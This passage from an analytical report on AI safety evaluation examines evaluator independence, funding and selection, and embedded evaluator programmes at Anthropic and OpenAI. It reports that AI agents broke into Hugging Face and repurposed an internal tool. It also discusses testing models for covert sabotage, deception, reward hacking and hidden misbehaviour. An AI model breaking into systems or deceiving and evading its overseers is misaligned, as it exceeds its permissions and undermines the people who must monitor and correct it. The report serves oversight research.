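Human red-teaming still has no agreed method. Two evaluators could follow AEF-1 in full and report very different attack success rates for the same model because they allowed different numbers of attempts. AEF-1's transparency rules should let a careful reader find the reason, but they wouldn't make the figures comparable. The ISO/IEC project is the most obvious place to develop a common method, although evaluators could agree on a small baseline sooner.

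The documents in the table also provide no way to establish that an evaluator is competent. Penetration testers can earn a recognised qualification, but a developer hiring someone to test a model for biological risk has to rely on reputation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if accreditation were required. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a report on a workshop that the European AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

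Accreditation could also come too early, because an accrediting body needs to know what good work looks like, and for some risks nobody knows. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk that people lose control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it. Companies also rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.

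This objection applies much less to rules about independence and reporting. An evaluator can disclose a job offer, list the versions it tested and publish the number of attempts before the science matures. Cotra's own remedy is to publish the evidence about risk so that other researchers can examine the reasoning and develop better standards. Companies will resist this when the evidence could help their competitors, which was the reason Anthropic gave for most of its redactions to METR's report.

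## How independent are evaluators, and who should choose and pay them?

Third-party evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. METR, a nonprofit that has examined several of the largest developers, refuses their fees, but each developer still decides whether to give it access. In 2026 critics have mostly attacked evaluators' donors and personal ties, but developers' control over access is probably the more serious problem. Almost everyone who tests unreleased models faces it, and no evaluator can remove it by adopting a stricter policy of its own.

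### How evaluators come to depend on developers

A developer that chooses its evaluator can influence the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose three evaluators would describe the same ambiguous evidence as alarming, mildly worrying and reassuring. A developer that has read their earlier reports can invite the third, and the public will get a sincere but lenient report. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around like this.

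Fees threaten an evaluator's independence most when one client supplies much of its income and could withhold the next contract. METR avoids this problem by taking no payment for evaluations. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, so that it doesn't subsidise them. Both policies are defensible, because charging avoids spending donors' money on a service that a rich company could afford, but it also gives the evaluator a financial reason to keep the developer happy.

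Evaluators also need a great deal of computing. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering (tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers meter and charge for the use of a model). A theft in March 2026 gives some idea of the amounts available. Attackers stole a METR key for using public models and ran up a bill of $600,000, and nobody noticed for weeks (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*). METR wasn't paying for the tokens. An organisation that uses free computing only to test the donor's model could manage without it if the testing ended, but one that also relies on it for wider research has more to lose.

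Some evaluators do other business with developers. Apollo Research is setting up a team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, and Gray Swan sells private testing and custom contests. Such a company could lose sales unrelated to the evaluation if its report is harsh. The AI Evaluator Forum says in its September 2026 letter that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, though how much business counts as significant is a matter of judgement.

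Individual evaluators have interests of their own. Developers hire people with the same skills, so an evaluator may be assessing a possible future employer. Evaluators may also have worked with the developer before. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. An evaluator with a friend or spouse at the developer may be reluctant to publish a finding that would hurt that person. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR added that it worked in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

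Donors can tie an evaluator less directly to the company it evaluates. A philanthropist may own shares in that company, or may be the main supporter of both the evaluator and its closest collaborators. A shared outlook is even harder to document. People who entered AI safety through the same books, employers and charities may agree about which risks matter before they look at any evidence. They might examine loss of control thoroughly but neglect fraud or bias, and no disclosure form would reveal this. Their outlook could also make a report too harsh if they were already convinced that the technology was extremely dangerous.

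### When it pays to soften a finding

Economists would describe the evaluator's problem as a comparison of two expected losses. An evaluator that cares only about its own interests gains by softening a finding when

q × V > d × R.

V is what future work with the developer is worth to the evaluator, and q is how much publishing the full finding raises the chance of losing that work. R is what the evaluator would lose if people discovered it had softened the finding, and d is the chance that they do.

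Suppose the future work is worth $4 million and a harsh finding raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. Reporting the finding honestly then has an expected cost of $1.2 million. If softening the finding has a 10% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the evaluator $6 million in donations and other work, the expected cost of softening is $600,000. The evaluator is therefore better off financially if it softens the finding.

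Now suppose the developer must admit the same evaluator for its next three releases, whatever the report says. This might reduce q to 5 percentage points, but not to zero, because the developer can still answer questions slowly or end the relationship afterwards. The expected cost of honesty drops to $200,000, and softening the report no longer pays, since in this example it pays only if q is above 15 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and with other values the guarantee might not be enough.

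Making discovery more likely can have the same effect. If another organisation examines the same evidence and publishes its own report, the chance of discovery, d, might rise from 10% to 40%, and the expected cost of softening would rise to $2.4 million. This supports the Forum's proposal that developers embed several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ. Secrecy makes discovery less likely. Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence behind METR's November 2026 assessment that few outsiders could tell whether the summary was fair or softened, however honest METR was.

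Refusing fees reduces V but doesn't eliminate it. METR earns nothing from an evaluation, but it needs access to do the work its donors support. An evaluator may also yield to this pressure without calculating anything, by choosing a milder adjective or giving the company the benefit of the doubt on a close question.

The model leaves out conscience, which may matter in a field where many people could earn more at a developer. METR's record with Anthropic is mildly encouraging. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. Anthropic kept working with METR, which has since reviewed parts of two Anthropic risk reports and evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. But companies often welcome a list of weaknesses they can fix, and a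 public conclusion that a release should wait would put much more strain on the relationship.

### The ties around METR

These questions became political in September 2026, when companies and officials were discussing who should evaluate frontier models in the absence of legislation. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing safety groups were too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and its donors have funded much AI safety work.

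The criticism focused on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's premises. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

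METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. It had also stated in its report that it took no payment from OpenAI for the work. If he joined afterwards, his board seat didn't give the investigator's household a role at OpenAI during the investigation. But a prospective appointment can also affect independence, as a pending job offer can, and the reported reply covers only when he joined.

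METR's funding rules are fairly strict. It relies mainly on donations and can't accept any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, though the published rule doesn't mention outside investors in those companies. METR names many of its supporters, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Transluce, also a nonprofit, publishes its own independence and transparency policy. It offers Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. If developers became major customers for it, the Forum's rule on other business would apply.

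METR has a sensible test for conflicts it can't avoid. Staff write down every detail and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it all would have "materially less trust in the assessment". An outsider could reasonably answer yes about the marriage and the shared offices. Gyges makes a similar point by comparing METR with an accounting firm, where someone who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict. None of this shows that a personal tie changed anything METR wrote.

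Gyges's argument about power is better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and named METR as an example. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR could deal with many of its personal ties by sending different staff or renting different offices, but it can't make its own access permanent.

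### Shared donors

Bak-Coleman's first post on the subject, from November 2026, covered all twelve organisations then in the AI Evaluator Forum. He mapped the links between them, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluation organisations, and staff move between all three.

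One of his examples is Page Hedley, chief executive of Guidelight, a member organisation. Hedley has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre, and head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which manages one of the pooled funds that support METR. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was a founding adviser at Transluce.

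Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to a charity with close ties to BP and Shell funding the environmental inspectors, and asks how people would react to that. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds. He answers that oversight has to look legitimate to the public, and that a structure like this one may not, even if everyone in it has good intentions and behaves well.

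The oil comparison is effective as an argument about trust, but it is weaker evidence of bias because the donors are less directly involved in the evaluation than a paying client is. For a donor's shares to affect a report, the evaluator would have to know about them, expect the donor to care, and fear losing the next grant. A map of connections can't show how often that happens, and people in any small specialised field will have many connections.

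Medicine offers a better way to study the question. Bak-Coleman links to a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review found that manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. Researchers could compare AI evaluators with different ties in the same way, but they would need far more evaluations of the same models than have been published so far.

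### Hiring from the laboratories

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on third-party safety evaluation, which supports the claim that the community is small. If evaluators rejected everyone who had worked for a developer, shared a house with a developer's employee or received a grant from the same charity, they would have very few experienced people left.

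The work also increasingly requires inside knowledge. In a post explaining METR's need for donations, Barnes writes that developers' safety arguments are becoming more complex and depend on details of how they trained a model and built its protections. METR therefore has to recruit people who might otherwise work for developers, and compete with developers on pay. Even a fully independent evaluator might accept a bad argument if it lacked the expertise to find the mistake.

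This is a good reason to hire such people, though they needn't also decide what a report concludes about their former employer. When American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology panels write medical guidelines, a member with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected by it, according to Bak-Coleman. An evaluator could adopt the same rule, letting a former OpenAI engineer explain what OpenAI's training records mean while colleagues without such ties write the conclusions.

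Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. But technical knowledge in AI goes out of date quickly, so a year's wait could remove much of what made someone worth hiring. Barring new evaluators only from assessing their former employer for a year or two would waste less of their expertise, since they could still work on other companies' models. For evaluators moving to industry, a ban on job talks with a company during its evaluation would be easy to follow and would deal with the most obvious conflict of interest.

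### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private firm audit their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI developer may do with a contractor.

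The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In the control group of 240 plants, nothing changed. For the other 233 they made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
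- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, so incompetence can't explain most of the false readings. Plants in the reformed group cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

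The result partly applies to AI evaluation. It shows that the same auditor can behave very differently when the client no longer controls the engagement, as the inequality predicts, and that better audits can change the behaviour of the audited companies. But the researchers tested the reforms as a package, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the fees or the repeat measurements.

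Repeat measurements are much harder in AI than for soot from a chimney, which a technician can check with the right instrument. No instrument shows whether a model would deceive its developer, so a second team might disagree with the first without proving it wrong. Simpler results, such as the success rate of a fixed set of attacks with a fixed number of attempts, would be much easier to check.

Gujarat also had many interchangeable commercial auditors and a regulator that could punish plants for polluting. AI has a few specialised evaluators, some of which refuse fees and exist because their founders worry about the technology. They are probably far more honest than the Gujarat auditors were before the reform, so the same reform would have less to correct. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about a future market of commercial AI auditors than about METR today.

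### Who could choose and pay instead?

Several proposals would take some of these decisions away from the developer. The table gives a simplified version of each. Some could be combined.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common practice now | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator's donors | The developer can drop a critical evaluator |
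| Pooled funding | Usually the developer | Several developers or donors, through a common fund | Selection and access stay with the developer |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Developers can stay out |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | Verifiers may compete by being lenient |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Political pressure, and access that is often voluntary |
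| Developers testing one another | The developers, by agreement | Each developer | Rivalry or mutual leniency |

**Pooled funding** breaks the link between one company's payment and one evaluator's income. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and the fund could pay evaluators a fixed rate. But developers would still decide which evaluators to invite. If most evaluators relied on one fund, they might also worry about offending its managers, which is close to Bak-Coleman's complaint about the existing charities.

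Under **assignment by a third body**, a developer would say what it needed tested, and the body would pick a qualified evaluator with no serious conflict of interest. Random choice, as in Gujarat, only makes sense when several evaluators can do the job. For a test of virology knowledge there might be only two or three, so the same evaluators would keep working with the same developers. Even so, an evaluator would no longer need a developer's goodwill to get the next assignment. The developer could still object on specific grounds, such as poor security, if it had to explain the objection to the body.

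The Federation of American Scientists combines both ideas in its plan for a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. The plan goes further than financial auditing in the United States, where a public board oversees the auditors of listed companies but each company still chooses and pays its own.

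The plan favours overseeing private auditors over having agencies do all the testing, partly because of two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*. It says these decisions constrain agencies' expertise and independence and will expose the agencies to more partisan influence. This concern is reasonable, but it also applies to the clearinghouse. An administration that wanted gentle audits could pressure whoever accredits and assigns the auditors. Spreading the audits among private organisations would make such pressure less effective, since officials would have to influence many separate judgements.

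The opt-in fee is the plan's weakest part. A company that expected a harsh auditor could stay out, or leave after a bad report, which would restore much of its present power. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits part of government procurement, which could give companies the strong reason they would need to remain if the rules accepted only auditors that the clearinghouse had assigned.

**Licensed private verifiers** would work under government rules and need government approval, which could be withdrawn. A developer would hire one from the approved list. This could bring in more evaluators and let each specialise, while the government needed only enough experts to supervise them. But if developers choose and pay, a verifier with a reputation for passing everyone may win the most business. The threat of losing its licence raises R in the inequality, but deters a verifier only if the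 regulator has a fair chance of discovering bad work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. It would have to repeat some audits itself, because reviewing paperwork would have missed the false readings in Gujarat.

Government institutes don't need fees or donations from anyone with shares in a developer, and they can use secret information about weapons and hacking. But their staff may hope to work for a developer one day, and their ministers may want AI companies to invest in the country. According to Curi, the White House would rather have the industry find ways to police itself. An institute that tests models by voluntary agreement also depends on developers for future access. Governments can also fund outside evaluators, as the UK AISI does with METR, giving them money that doesn't come from developers or private donors.

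**Developers testing one another** would solve the shortage of skilled evaluators. A rival knows how to get the most out of a model and has no reason to judge it leniently. In September 2026, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models, though some people thought this unlikely because they compete so fiercely. In a more modest exercise in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results.

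A rival developer might exaggerate a weakness to win customers, or look for trade secrets during deeper tests. Two companies that test each other regularly could also begin to soften their criticism of each other. Medical guideline panels rightly treat a tie to a competitor as a conflict of interest. Peer testing can find attacks that a less experienced team would miss, but someone without a product to sell should judge what the results mean.

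The strongest arrangement would combine parts of these schemes. A neutral body would assign evaluators, a compulsory levy on developers would pay them, and they would have guaranteed access for several releases. Another team would repeat a sample of their work. Most of this would need a legal duty on developers, since a company could otherwise punish evaluators for a critical report by leaving the scheme.

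### What an investigation costs

Such a scheme would have to fund investigations that METR itself says cost about $400,000 for six days and more than $10 million for two months. The longer investigation costs more than twice as much per day, presumably because it involves more people or computing.

Private donors can pay for a few two-month investigations. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough for at most seven if it spent the money on nothing else.

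Governments would also find these investigations expensive. Six two-month investigations would take most of the UK AISI's annual budget of £66 million. Smaller institutes could hardly afford one, and small commercial evaluators couldn't pay upfront in the hope of recovering the cost later.

Frontier developers are the only private organisations that could easily pay for this work year after year. If five of them each contributed $20 million annually, the fund could support about nine two-month investigations a year. Refusing all money from developers has helped METR establish its independence, but that policy would be hard to extend to frequent, deep investigations of every major company. Developers will probably have to supply much of the money, which makes it more important that they don't also choose who receives it.

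## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI developer, with access to its internal systems, documents and staff. Conventional third-party testers mostly examine the final model, while embedded teams can also study how the developer trained it, how employees use it before release and whether the company's monitoring works. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting such teams. These evaluators see more than outsiders did a year earlier, but the companies still set the terms and can withhold much of the evidence from publication.

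### From one red-teamer to a general pledge

In an early example, which METR reported in March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. METR's May report on four companies drew on "a recent embedded red-teaming exercise", probably the same one. METR did most of the work for that report from outside the companies, using models and internal information that they shared. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information could appear in the public version. METR designed the four-company exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to launch anything.

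Interest in going further grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei wanted the evaluators to verify that a company kept its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a matching pledge on 12 September, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

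Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says it started the programme because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety. Some of the material would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this material and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

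OpenAI announced its own pilots with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is examining whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model earns rewards for good results. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess the company's monitoring. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

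### The five conditions

On 18 September, after the pledges but before either programme, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter setting out five minimum conditions for embedding to be credible. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and they accept no reward that depends on their findings.
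2. **Several viewpoints.** A company embeds more than one organisation, covering different risks. It lets them explain where they disagree with one another and with its employees.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can redact a report only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
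4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company does not punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. The signatories want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that evaluators can count on even after a harsh report.
5. **Employee-level access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one. Data belonging to customers and other third parties is exempt.

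Several signatories work for evaluators such as Transluce, METR and SecureBio, so the list partly reflects the terms on which they would like to work. It is still a good yardstick because it is specific and the signatories committed to it before the contracts existed. They add that the list is incomplete and that embedding should complement other oversight, such as public disclosure and wider access for independent researchers.

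### The terms of each arrangement

Transluce describes its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research describes its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives several practical details of Anthropic's arrangement with METR. The table compares the main published terms. An agreement may include a term even where the table shows a dash.

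| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | Four months | – | – | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Staff | Six | Six | – | – | – |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | In the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one training run | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents |
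| Pay | No fee, under METR's own policy | – | No fee, under METR's own policy | – | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Approval of staff | – | – | – | – | OpenAI reviews and approves each person |
| Talks with employees | – | Pre-approved contacts; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others | – | – | – |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not of a finding because it is unfavourable | – | – | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
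| Publication | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | – | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | One public report, covering released models only; the full version goes to a board committee |
| Disputes | – | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the board committee, which Transluce can also approach directly |

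OpenAI's common protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the time the company gets to respond before publication.

These terms are a clear improvement on the ones they replaced. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an engagement that METR began before the October announcement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The new programme removes the veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). This matters even though Anthropic did not use the veto here, because the public would be unlikely to hear of a review that a company had blocked.

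OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Contract excerpts it published in November 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can ask for redactions. The 2025 excerpts also treated results from unreleased models as confidential, and Transluce still can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

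### How much the evaluators can see

Anthropic describes METR's access in almost the same words as the Forum's fifth condition. OpenAI's pilots are clearly narrower. Transluce says it has more access than outside evaluators have generally had, but that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Critics made the same complaint when OpenAI announced the programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She added that none of them could read Slack, the company's internal chat system. An assessor who lacks Slack and can discuss company matters only with approved staff has less access than an ordinary employee.

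OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims".

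OpenAI is right that the practice is new, although the Forum's letter had been public for two months and offered at least a draft standard. A narrow start also has practical advantages. Transluce has six weeks, and a small team that tried to read everything in that time would learn little. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, which may be more useful than a shallow look at ten runs.

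Serious problems can arise outside an evaluator's narrow scope. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had earlier turned an internal software tool into a message board. An evaluator confined to reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests might never have come across that tool. An employee could have found it by chance, asked a colleague what it was for, or seen someone complain about it in chat. When the company grants access item by item, evaluators need to know what to ask for, so they are most likely to miss problems that nobody has thought of yet.

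Chat messages would help with this because staff often mention a worry there before anyone writes it up. They also contain personal matters, legal advice and customers' business, which OpenAI has good reason to keep from outsiders. OpenAI could give evaluators access to the channels about training, monitoring and incidents and keep the rest closed. The Forum's fifth condition already exempts customers' data, so this compromise would come fairly close to meeting it.

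Transluce can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This puts useful pressure on OpenAI to agree.

Mowshowitz thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the White House accord, an industry pledge to work with outside evaluators, but not the separate promise Altman made on 12 September. He notes that OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the accord and does not mention Altman's promise. He is still glad that they exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, and hopes they will lead to fuller access. That hope has some basis, because OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

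### Conversations with employees

Von Arx told NPR that interviews matter because employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Interviews are especially useful to small teams, since a helpful employee can save them weeks by pointing them to the right log. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo Research has six at OpenAI, and neither team can read more than a fraction of what a frontier developer produces. Gyges had argued in September that METR lacked the staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

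Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee therefore couldn't discuss a complaint about a manager's safety decision without the company knowing first, and many would probably decide not to raise it.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, if its access covers them, or ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't report the remark.

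The rule has a sensible purpose, since engineers misremember, exaggerate, or know only part of a story, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. Evaluators should check what people tell them anyway, but confirmation by the company is a poor substitute for checking, because the company has the most to lose from an embarrassing answer. The rule would work better if Apollo had automatic access to the records it needed to test an employee's claim.

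Employees also have reason to be careful. In early October 2026, after Altman's pledge but before the pilots began, OpenAI dismissed three researchers. OpenAI said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that all three worked on safety and that the company accused them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

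Any company that holds dangerous or valuable secrets needs to control who shares them. A formal programme with vetted evaluators and secure rooms would protect little if employees could give documents to any outsider they trusted. On this view, the dismissals and the embedded pilots are consistent because both keep sensitive information in approved channels.

One counterargument is that the charge is still unproven. What an employee shared and why also matter, because a safety researcher warning an evaluator about a hazard is very different from one leaking a product plan. Approved channels are less reassuring when the company that might be embarrassed designs them. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions of the pilots unacceptable.

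Whoever was right about the three researchers, their dismissal exposes a gap in the Forum's letter. The fourth condition is protection from retaliation for evaluators, and the fifth is candid conversations with staff, but neither protects employees who speak candidly. The employees who know most about a company's problems therefore have good reason to stay quiet. A developer could fix this by promising in writing that staff may discuss safety with an embedded evaluator, who is already bound to confidentiality, without asking permission or risking their jobs.

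### Why evaluators need to publish the limits of their access

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the OpenAI pilot. Transluce and METR have negotiated similar rights. Without them, readers can't tell how far to trust a reassuring report.

Suppose a developer has carried out ten large training runs, one of which may have taught a model to hide its misbehaviour, and that an evaluator would always recognise the problem from the right records. If the evaluator studies all ten runs and finds nothing, the problem isn't there. If it can study only one, picked at random, it will miss an existing problem nine times out of ten. A reader who initially put the chance of a problem at 50% should lower that estimate to zero if the evaluator found nothing in all ten runs, but only to about 47% if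 it found nothing in the one run it studied. The evaluator could publish the same sentence in both cases, "we found no evidence of hidden misbehaviour".

If the company chose the run, the reader can't do even this calculation, because the company may have picked the run it was most confident about. An evaluator that can say "we saw one run in ten, and the company selected it" prevents a misunderstanding that would favour the developer. The company also has less reason to refuse access if the refusal will appear in the report.

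Redactions create a similar problem. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. That principle is right but can be hard to apply, since the most damaging evidence about a company's training methods is often confidential. Apollo can at least explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them.

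METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, and METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to withhold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, whereas the Forum's third condition allows redactions only to protect a short list of critical interests.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may prove the most serious limit on the Transluce pilot. One of the main arguments for embedding evaluators is that models can do harm inside a company before the public uses them. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public will see results only for models that OpenAI has already released. If the internal model proved much more deceptive than its predecessors, Transluce could tell the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's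 board, which will receive the unredacted report. This meets the part of the third condition about access to the board, but it protects the public only if the committee is willing to act on a warning that outsiders can't see.

### Independence inside the building

Evaluators who work inside a company find it harder to stay independent because they depend on it for their daily work. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Yet METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies, and Transluce will use devices, computing and workspace from OpenAI. There may be no safer way to handle a developer's secrets, but a company that owns the computers could in principle see what the evaluators are searching for, and evaluators who share an office with the people they assess will get to know them. OpenAI's protocols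 include cooling-off periods, which address the risk that evaluators start to think of the host as a future employer.

OpenAI also has the power to approve Transluce's staff, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate grounds, but "confidentiality" is broad enough to exclude someone who has used inside knowledge to criticise the company. Transluce could guard against this by reporting how many of its candidates OpenAI rejected and why, without naming them.

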